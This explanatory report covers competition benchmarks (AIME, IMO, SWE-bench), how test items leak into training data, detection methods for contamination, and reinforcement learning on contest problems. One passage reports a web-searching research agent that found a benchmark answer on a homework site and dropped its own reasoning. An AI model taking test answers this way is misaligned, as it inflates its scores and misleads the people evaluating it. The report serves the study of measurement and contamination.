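# Competition Benchmarks as Reinforcement Learning Data, and the Problem of Benchmark Contamination

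## AIME, olympiad problems and SWE-bench, and what contamination means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare language models. Some of the best-known benchmarks take their tasks from mathematics competitions for school students or from the bug reports of open-source software. Developers also train models on these kinds of tasks by having a model attempt them repeatedly and rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic check. The same kind of problem, and sometimes the very same problem, can therefore appear in both training and testing. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model is exposed to test items, their answers or close copies of them before it is tested on those items. Its score may then be a poor measure of how it would do on problems it has not seen.

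### The three kinds of task

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is the stage between the large American school contests and the national olympiad. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has run it since 1983, and invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on one earlier exam, the AMC 10, and at least the top 5% on another, the AMC 12. Contestants have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. According to the MAA, each correct answer earns one point, with no penalty for wrong answers. The exam has two versions each year, AIME I and AIME II, and a student may take only one.

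AI evaluators usually give a model both of the year's AIME exams, so "AIME 2026" as a benchmark means 30 questions. The scorer in Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of a public collection of evaluation code, strips the formatting from the model's final answer and compares the number with the key, so grading doesn't require a mathematician. There are a thousand possible answers, so a blind guess is rarely right. But a model can still get the point by reaching the right integer through bad reasoning, because only the final answer is graded.

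The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for complete proofs to six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, with partial credit, so a perfect score is 42. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), a team's leaders and a separate group of coordinators each assess the team's scripts against an approved marking scheme, then meet to agree on the marks. An AI evaluator who wants to use olympiad problems must find expert graders, use another model as the grader, or use only problems with a single checkable answer. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to score 42, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

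SWE-bench tests whether a model can resolve real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An "issue" is a bug report or feature request, and a "pull request" is a proposed change to the code. To build the benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. The model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to write a patch. The human-written fix, called the "gold patch", edits about 33 lines on average.

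Two sets of hidden tests grade the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a simple example from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, in which the issue reports that a function named kernS crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test calls kernS on that input and checks that it returns the right expression, so it fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second set contains tests that passed before the fix and must still pass, which catches patches that fix the bug but break something else. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 of these per task.

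AI developers came to report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. OpenAI had asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks because some tests rejected correct work. One test required a warning message in exact words that appeared nowhere in the issue. Unlike contamination, which usually raises scores, such faults lower them. OpenAI later found similar faults among the 500 tasks. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) notes that the tasks are mostly small, with the screeners expecting an experienced engineer to need under an hour for about 90% of them, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

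### One attempt, many attempts, and luck

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Evaluators distinguish pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three example programming problems that the model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The chance of solving the second problem at least once rises to about 0.84 with ten attempts, and the chance for the third rises to about 0.39 with a hundred. Across all 164 problems in the paper's test set, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

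In practice nobody knows p. Chen and colleagues generate n attempts per problem (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible draws of k attempts that contain at least one success. They then average over the problems. Putting the observed rate c/n into the simpler formula gives a figure that is too low on average. Take one success in 200 attempts, with k = 100. The simple formula gives 0.39, but the one lucky attempt falls in exactly half of all draws of 100, so the better estimate is 0.5.

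Pass@1 and pass@8 can differ widely on AIME. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a model with a pass@1 of about 28% on AIME 2024 and a pass@8 of about 57%. If all 30 questions were equally hard for that model, eight attempts at each would solve more than 90% of them. Its successes must therefore be concentrated on some questions, while it almost never solves others. The model can learn through reinforcement learning from the questions in between, which it solves occasionally, because a reward can only reinforce a solution that the model sometimes produces.

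Thirty questions also make for a noisy test. Suppose a model has an even chance on every question. The standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance between the result of one run and the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5/30}\approx 0.091$$

or about 9 percentage points. One question is worth 3.3 points. Two standard errors either way take in everything from about 32% to 68%. If one model scores 47% on a single run and another 57%, they differ by three questions, and luck could easily explain that.

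Real runs show similar variation. Inspect Evals reports that one small OpenAI model scored 77% on AIME 2026, with a standard error of 7.9 points, and another scored 40%, with a standard error of 9.1. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes 50 runs per model on AIME 2025, in which the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ranged from 30% to 70%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs for nine models run 20 times each, with the problem worst on the smallest tests. It recommends averaging at least ten runs. Averaging only addresses variation between runs, however. The test still has just 30 questions, and a model may happen to suit one year's paper. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) argues more generally for treating evaluations as statistical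 experiments and reporting their precision.

### Why a test must be held out

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web, and its parameters are adjusted after each error. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes attempts like those more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as matching a known answer or passing tests, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Test items can enter the training data at any of these stages.

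A model's score on last year's AIME is useful as an estimate of how it would do on similar problems, since the 30 answers themselves are already public. That estimate requires a held-out test, one whose items were not used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares a leaked test to an exam that some students have seen beforehand, with solutions, and notes that even those who have not memorized it will do better than students who never saw it.

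Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's regulations, problems should be new and unused in any other competition, and the shortlist stays confidential until the following year's olympiad is over. But the six chosen problems become public as soon as the contest ends, and solutions then spread across the web, where pre-training text comes from. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 test problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories already held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

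### How a test stops being held out

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of a question in the training text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index of 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and searched it for the questions of 24 benchmarks. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared in the text. Three of the 30 AIME 2024 questions met this threshold in a web crawl from January 2025. None did in two older collections that end in 2020 and 2022, before the exam was held. The January crawl also contained one SWE-bench task in 500. This low figure is only slightly reassuring, because the crawl covers web pages and developers also collect code repositories directly. Brand and Denain rate the contamination risk of SWE-bench Verified as high because the code, its later changes and the issues are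 all public and make attractive training data.

A leaked answer does more damage than a leaked question alone. Xu and colleagues found that 58% of the contaminated items in the January crawl, across all benchmarks, appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. Another 6% appeared with the answer in ordinary prose, and about 30% appeared without the answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways that benchmark items get into training data: scraped copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that work through the problems, fine-tuning sets with benchmark-like questions, and deliberate inclusion to improve a leaderboard ranking.

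For SWE-bench, the leaked answer is the gold patch or any later version of the project, since that contains the fix. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of leakage and found that most models did about as well on issues from before that year as on newer ones. But the best model then solved fewer than 5% of the tasks even when given the right files, so any effect of recall would have been hard to detect.

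Training data can also contain semantic duplicates, which say the same thing as a test item in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use the working definition that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. In the public training data of the model Olmo 3, they found a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method. Decontamination, the removal of test items from training data, mostly works by matching strings of characters, and these two programs share few. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed, the best single filter caught 6.5%. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented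 Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, discussion threads and text distilled from other models can also remain after exact copies are removed.

Training on the same kind of task as the test is not contamination if the test questions are new, because the model has seen none of them. For example, a developer might train a model on every AIME before 2026 and then test it on AIME 2026, just as students prepare with past exams. This training still makes models harder to compare, because a model trained on thousands of integer-answer contest problems may outscore one that was not, even if it is no better at mathematics in general. It can also be hard to tell a new problem from a semantic duplicate of an old one, since contest problems share ideas. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the difference on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and found that fine-tuning on the most similar training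 texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score.

Leaks can also happen through the developer's choices. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a model, runs each on AIME and keeps the best. No question has entered the training data, but if every version has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the best score will be around 64% by luck alone. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this kind of repeated selection "hill-climbing". They saw a similar pattern when models trained by reinforcement learning did much worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024.

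A model with web access can also look up the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied web-searching agents on six medical benchmarks and separated three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, the search results point to the benchmark itself rather than to anything about medicine. In the second, they include pages that contain the question or its source text but no answer. In the third, the pages contain the answer as well. In one recorded run, an agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework site, and abandoned its previous line of reasoning. Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. Searching the training data would not reveal them, because they happen after training. An agent working on a SWE-bench task with open internet access could find the original pull request in the same way, so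 evaluators have good reason to block that access.

### Why checkable problems end up in training

Jimenez and colleagues observe that a benchmark task has to be hard for existing models while its solutions stay easy to verify. Tasks for reinforcement learning need nearly the same properties. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, the reward does not separate good attempts from bad ones, and if a person had to grade each attempt, training would be too slow. An AIME answer key or a SWE-bench test suite can grade any number of attempts with little effort, so the script that scores the benchmark can also supply the reward for training. Olympiad proofs are harder to use this way because a person or a model has to read them.

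Jimenez and colleagues also released 19,000 issues with their fixes as training data, drawn from 37 projects not used in the test set. They did not require the fixes to include tests, which let them collect far more. This data was enough for fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate the human patch, but reinforcement learning on the same issues would also need tests to run on the model's patches.

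## 2020 to 2024: test questions in web data and the first ways to find them

In 2020, researchers mostly thought of contamination as an accident. Developers had begun to train language models on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages too large for anyone to read, and some of those pages contained test questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, described searching for test questions in so much text as a new area without established practices, and said that developers commonly trained large models without checking for them.

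### Matching runs of words

The check looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For GPT-3, a test item counted as potentially leaked if any 13-word run in it also appeared in the training text. For example, GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic that OpenAI released a year after GPT-3, has a question about a woman named Janet who keeps ducks. It includes the 13 words "She eats three for breakfast every morning and bakes muffins for her friends". A web page in the training text with the same words in the same order would be enough to flag the question, whether or not the page also gave the answer.

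Brown and colleagues had planned to delete all overlaps between the benchmarks and the training data before training GPT-3. A bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured the effect on its scores instead. For each benchmark, they removed the flagged items, scored GPT-3 on the "clean" remainder, and compared that with its score on the full set. They flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed.

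Many of the flags were false alarms. The check flagged over 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension tests, but in every overlap the researchers inspected, the training data held only the passage, not the questions about it. The training data did contain 132 Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the clean part of that test, and the paper marks the result with an asterisk. Several language-modeling tests built from Wikipedia and children's books were almost entirely in the training data, so the researchers dropped them.

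The comparison can mislead because the clean items may be easier or harder than the flagged ones. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean items. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so Brown and colleagues suspected, but couldn't prove, that the flagged items were easier. The comparison is also unreliable when the check flags nearly every item. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a later model trained on 1.6 trillion word fragments, applied much the same check and flagged 962 of 1,000 items in one test of logical inference. A score on the remaining 38 would have a standard error of about 8 points.

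Brown and colleagues concluded that contamination was probably frequent but that its effects "may not be as large as feared". This was a fair reading of their results, and it made contamination seem like a routine data-cleaning problem. It implied that a developer with a good, bug-free filter could delete the overlaps and trust the scores.

The filter's accuracy depends partly on n. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 words and found that, for almost every model and benchmark, runs longer than 8 words missed items that raised scores. The 13-word rule therefore let some harmful text through, and it also flagged a lot of harmless text. Other researchers, including Xu and colleagues, measured how much of an item matched instead of looking for a single match. Xu and colleagues used an 80% threshold taken from Meta's Llama 2 report.

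### Paraphrases that escape the filter

No choice of n helps much against rewording. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the duck question in which Janet "consumes three of them for her morning meal" and "uses four to bake muffins". The numbers and the answer ($18 a day) are the same, but the two versions share at most four words in a row. A filter that looks for runs of 13 words, or even 5, would leave the paraphrase in the training data.

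Yang and colleagues tested how much this could matter by fine-tuning small models on reworded test sets. They had a strong language model reword each set, and try again whenever an overlap check still caught the result. Llama 2 13B rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. On HumanEval, the programming test that OpenAI had written for Codex, CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0%. Even training on solutions translated from Python into C raised CodeLlama's score to 48.2%.

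These numbers are a worst case, because the models trained only on the reworded test and, in the MMLU experiment, went through it 16 times. A few paraphrases scattered through a trillion words of web text would surely have a smaller effect, but the experiment did not measure how much smaller.

Yang and colleagues also built a better filter. For each test item, it finds the most similar training texts by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means. GPT-4 then judges whether any of those texts is a reworded copy. In samples from public pre-training collections, they found overlaps with 8% to 18% of HumanEval. They also found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by GPT-3.5. So a developer can contaminate a model by training it on another model's output, even if nobody copied the test. The filter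 works only for someone who has the training data, and it finds more matches when it searches more data. With a similar two-step method, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked.

### Testing a model without its training data

Most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so an outside auditor can examine only the model. The auditor can show the model the first part of a test question and see whether it writes the rest, a method that researchers returned to in 2025. Yang and colleagues did not consider it definitive. A model can complete a question it has never seen, and a model trained on paraphrases will not reproduce the original wording.

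Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to get statistical evidence. Benchmarks usually circulate as a file with the questions in a fixed order, and often that order is arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to favor it. But a model that has trained on the file may have learned that question 2 follows question 1, and will then assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. The test goes as follows:

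1. Join the questions in their published order and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive fragment of text. The total is the log probability of the whole file.
2. Shuffle the questions at random m times, and compute the same total for each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffles that the model rates as more probable than the published order. Call this number b.
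4. Compute the p-value:

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Suppose an auditor makes 99 shuffles and the model assigns two of them a higher probability than the published order. The published order then ranks third out of 100, so p = 3/100 = 0.03. If the model had never seen the file, the published order would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and it would rank in the top three only 3% of the time. An auditor who reports contamination whenever p is at most 0.05 will therefore wrongly flag a clean model at most 5% of the time, a guarantee that earlier methods lacked.

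With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/100, even if the published order beats every one of them. Getting to one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues avoid this by cutting the file into pieces, for example 50 pieces of 20 questions each, and shuffling only within each piece. For piece i they compute

$$s_i=\log p(\text{published order})-\text{average of }\log p(\text{shuffled order})$$

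and then use a t-test, a standard test for whether an average differs from zero, to check whether the $s_i$ are positive on average. Many small preferences for the published order can add up to very strong evidence this way.

They tried the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained on data containing ten planted test sets, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. Every test set planted at least ten times gave a p-value of around 2 in 100 billion or lower. The three planted once gave p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, which provide no evidence of contamination. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

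Then they examined four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks, and found little sign that the models had trained on the files. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the science test ARC-Easy. Across several dozen tests, chance alone could just barely produce a value that low. For GSM8K, the p-values were 0.59 for Llama 2 and 0.51 for Mistral.

However, a clean result rules out very little, because the test detects only verbatim copies in the published order. It would miss paraphrases, single questions quoted on a forum, and a file whose questions the developer had shuffled before training. It also needs access to the model's probabilities and a benchmark whose questions are in no meaningful order. An AIME paper would be a poor candidate because it is short and its questions run roughly from easy to hard.

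### How much exposure raised scores

In 2024 two groups tried to measure how many points leaked test questions added to models' scores, which can't be determined just by finding a leak. One group wrote a new test, and the other searched the training data.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made a new version of GSM8K called GSM1k. Human writers, who were not allowed to use language models, wrote 2,108 new word problems. Checks on answers and quality, and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers, left 1,205. Comparing scores on the two tests only works if they are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways. People shown four GSM8K questions and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Other volunteers solved an average of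 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two language models from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both.

In the final version of the paper, the largest drop on the new questions was 8 points:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
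| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The drop measured for any single model is uncertain. With tests of this size, a gap of up to 4 points in a mid-scoring model could be due to chance. The prompt also affects the result. With different worked examples and a different answer format, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. The pattern across families of models is more convincing. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and in the Mistral family did worse on the new questions, while the scores of the strongest models of the time hardly changed. Even the models with large drops could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems.

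To see whether leaked questions explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models with larger drops also gave GSM8K's text a higher probability, as one would expect if they had trained on it. The rank correlation was positive but only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the test a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models showed almost no drop even though their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on very similar problems, or picked the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K. A rebuilt test measures the combined effect of these causes and can't separate copied questions from the rest. It also can't show whether the strongest models had avoided the leaked questions, or had seen them and become good enough that it no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues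 lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop and they doubt that the company filtered the data for that one model more carefully.

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) studied models whose training data was public. They searched two large collections, the Pile and the Stack, for programs similar to the reference solutions in HumanEval and MBPP. They first counted the character changes needed to turn one program into the other. Then they ran the 500 closest matches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming classes that compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names. For example, one MBPP problem is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different. The Stack contains a function called is_simple that runs the same comparison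 on a graph. It scored 93 out of 100 for structural similarity and 79 for character similarity.

Riddell and colleagues found perfect matches in the Stack for 20.8% of MBPP problems and 18.9% of HumanEval problems, and in the Pile for 3.6% and 12.2%. The Stack's creators had already filtered it for both benchmarks by string matching, so this filtering was not enough. StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP problems with the closest matches and 22% of the tenth with the most distant ones. When the researchers excluded problems with perfect matches, its score fell from 41.6% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 30.5% to 22.6% on HumanEval.

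For MBPP, at least, the problems with a perfect match in the Stack don't seem to have been easier than the rest. Riddell and colleagues tested this because programs that are common on the web, such as textbook exercises, might also be easy to solve. StarCoderBase solved 71% of the 104 matched problems. CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, where almost none of these 104 had a match, solved only 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of MBPP overall. The same test is less informative for HumanEval, since most of the problems with a match in the Pile also had one in the Stack.

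The matches are imperfect. For a problem about counting positive numbers, Dolos gave a score of 100 to a function that counts numbers that are zero or below. Searching for one reference solution also misses every other correct way to write the program. Exposure did not guarantee success either, since StarCoderBase failed some problems, including one solved by returning n − 1, even though similar solutions appeared ten or more times in its training data.

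### MATH-500, a test set that became training data

Meanwhile, a team at OpenAI had deliberately and openly trained on test problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, including AIME. The creators of MATH had split it into 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used MATH to train a reward model, a model that scores another model's solutions. They trained it on solutions in which people had marked each step as right, wrong or neutral.

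As the project grew, the team worried that the reward model would fit the 7,500 training problems too closely, because they were collecting marks on many solutions to each one. They moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and kept 500, chosen at random, for testing. Those 500 are now the benchmark MATH-500. The team released all 800,000 step marks, which cover about 12,000 problems. Anyone who trains on them can no longer use the full original test set as a held-out test.

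This was legitimate, since the team published the split and tested only on the 500 problems they had kept back. But it shows that a test is "held out" only in relation to a particular model. Those 500 problems had been public for years and were no newer than the other 4,500. Lightman and colleagues searched part of their own training data for matching n-grams, but warned that this gave no strong guarantee against contamination, because people post reworded problems online. They also tried the reward model on questions from recent exams, which the underlying model could not have seen in pre-training. The reward model picked correct solutions 73% of the time, compared with 61% for a simple majority vote among the attempts.

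### Tests with dates

Yang and colleagues had called for new exams that evaluators would use only once, like the rounds of a programming contest. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, came close to this by collecting problems from three contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recording the date of each contest. Their collection had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. Evaluators test a model only on problems that appeared after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published the cutoff. They don't need to search the training data, because the model can't have trained on problems written later.

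The dates also let researchers look for past leaks by plotting a model's score against the month the problems appeared. The base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model, released in autumn 2023, solved about 60% of LeetCode's problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. GPT-4o's score fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, when OpenAI says its training data ends. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

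DeepSeek had most likely trained on LeetCode's older problems. LeetCode might have set harder problems that autumn, but GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop on the same problems. All the models' scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly level. A single bad month means little by itself, because there were about 18 problems a month.

Jain and colleagues also compared the easy part of their benchmark with an extended version of HumanEval. Base models and closed commercial models did about equally well on both, but many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval. One small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on the extended HumanEval and 26.3% on the easy problems in the new benchmark. The gap could come from leaked questions or from fine-tuning on a narrow set of short exercises that resemble HumanEval, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

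Testing a model on problems published after its training data was collected only rules out that the data contained the exact questions. A problem that reworks an old one, or extensive training on past contests, can still raise the model's score. These problems also soon stop being useful for testing newer models, because developers can train on them.

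## Early 2025: past competition problems as reinforcement learning data

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had released a similar model, o1, in 2024 but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek published its method, which relied heavily on competition problems with known answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written solutions to imitate. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Other researchers quickly began to copy the approach, and old contest problems, which were no longer much use as tests, became valuable as training data.

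### From contest problem to training task

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, give an example of how to prepare a problem. The original problem states that

$$x^2+y^2-22x-16y+113=0$$

and asks for the smallest possible value of x. The answer contains a square root, and a program can easily misread such expressions. So Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the question. The new version says that the answer has the form $k-m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for k + m + n, which is a single integer, as on AIME. Their dataset, DAPO-Math-17K, contains about 17,000 problems with integer answers.

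The equation describes a circle with center (11, 8) and radius $\sqrt{72}=6\sqrt{2}$. The smallest x is therefore $11-6\sqrt{2}$, and the answer to the rewritten question is 11 + 6 + 2 = 19. Training on the problem goes as follows:

1. The model writes several different attempts.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt. The model has to put it in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the program can find it.
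3. The program compares each answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

The updated model then attempts the next batch of problems. For R1-Zero, each batch had 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 batches, or more than five million attempts. Guo and colleagues also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but did not grade the reasoning itself.

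The circle problem shows what such a check can miss. The worked answer that Yu and colleagues print, $11-2\sqrt{6}$, is wrong because the 2 and the 6 are swapped. The sum is still 19, so an attempt with the same mistake would earn the full reward. The rewritten question also doesn't ask for the square root in simplest form, so a model that correctly found $11-\sqrt{72}$ could answer 11 + 1 + 72 = 84 and get no reward. Training can evidently still work with some errors like these, as long as the reward is right most of the time.

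### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek turned the rewards into parameter changes with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual algorithm until then, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult when the reward comes only at the end of a long solution. GRPO removes the second model and instead compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same problem.

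Suppose the model makes G attempts, with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. The "advantage" of attempt i is the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training then adjusts the parameters to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{ref})\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i|q)}$$

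The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $J(\theta)$ is the quantity that training tries to increase.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems q from the training set and over the groups of attempts at them.
- $o_i$ is the text of attempt i.
- $\pi_\theta(o_i|q)$ is the probability that the current model would write that text in response to q, and $\pi_{old}(o_i|q)$ is the same probability for the version of the model that made the attempts.
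- $\rho_i$ is the ratio of these two probabilities. It starts at 1, and a value of 1.1 means that the attempt has become 10% more likely.
- "clip" keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number that the developer chooses.
- $\pi_{ref}$ is a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the same model. $D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{ref})$ measures how far the current model has moved away from it, and $\beta$ sets how much this distance counts against the model. DeepSeek used a $\beta$ of 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 batches.

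DeepSeek estimates the distance between the two models as $z-\log z-1$, where $z=\pi_{ref}(o_i|q)/\pi_\theta(o_i|q)$ is the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the attempt. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

J increases when attempts with a positive advantage become more likely or attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the model. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, J stops growing once a correct attempt has become 20% more likely. Yu and colleagues found that this makes rare ideas especially hard to reinforce. A word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a word with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. They therefore raised the upper limit to 28%.

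Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the circle problem and two of them end in 19. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. The advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx+1.73\quad\text{(correct)},\qquad\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx-0.58\quad\text{(wrong)}$$

Training therefore makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, pushing each wrong attempt about a third as hard as each correct one. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rarer success gets a stronger push. Over many batches, these updates to the parameters may take a model from solving problems like this one time in four to solving them nearly every time.

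Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, even the words in wasted or mistaken steps of a solution that happened to reach the right answer. Such steps can persist for a while, but they should become less common if they usually lead to wrong answers.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Apart from the small $\beta$ term, the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 16 attempts will all fail in 44% of cases ($0.95^{16}\approx0.44$). At a 1% success rate, this rises to 85%. Problems that are too easy are just as useless, and more of the training set becomes too easy as the model improves.

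Developers therefore filter problems by difficulty. During training, Yu and colleagues discard every group in which all the attempts got the same reward, and draw new problems until the batch is full. When they added this step to their other changes, their model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%. In August 2026, *Learning from Hard Prompts* built on both the method and the dataset. *Beyond Variance* (2026) measures a model's success rate on many problems and then trains it on only two, one easy and one hard. One of the two came from AIME 2025, so the researchers removed that question from their test.

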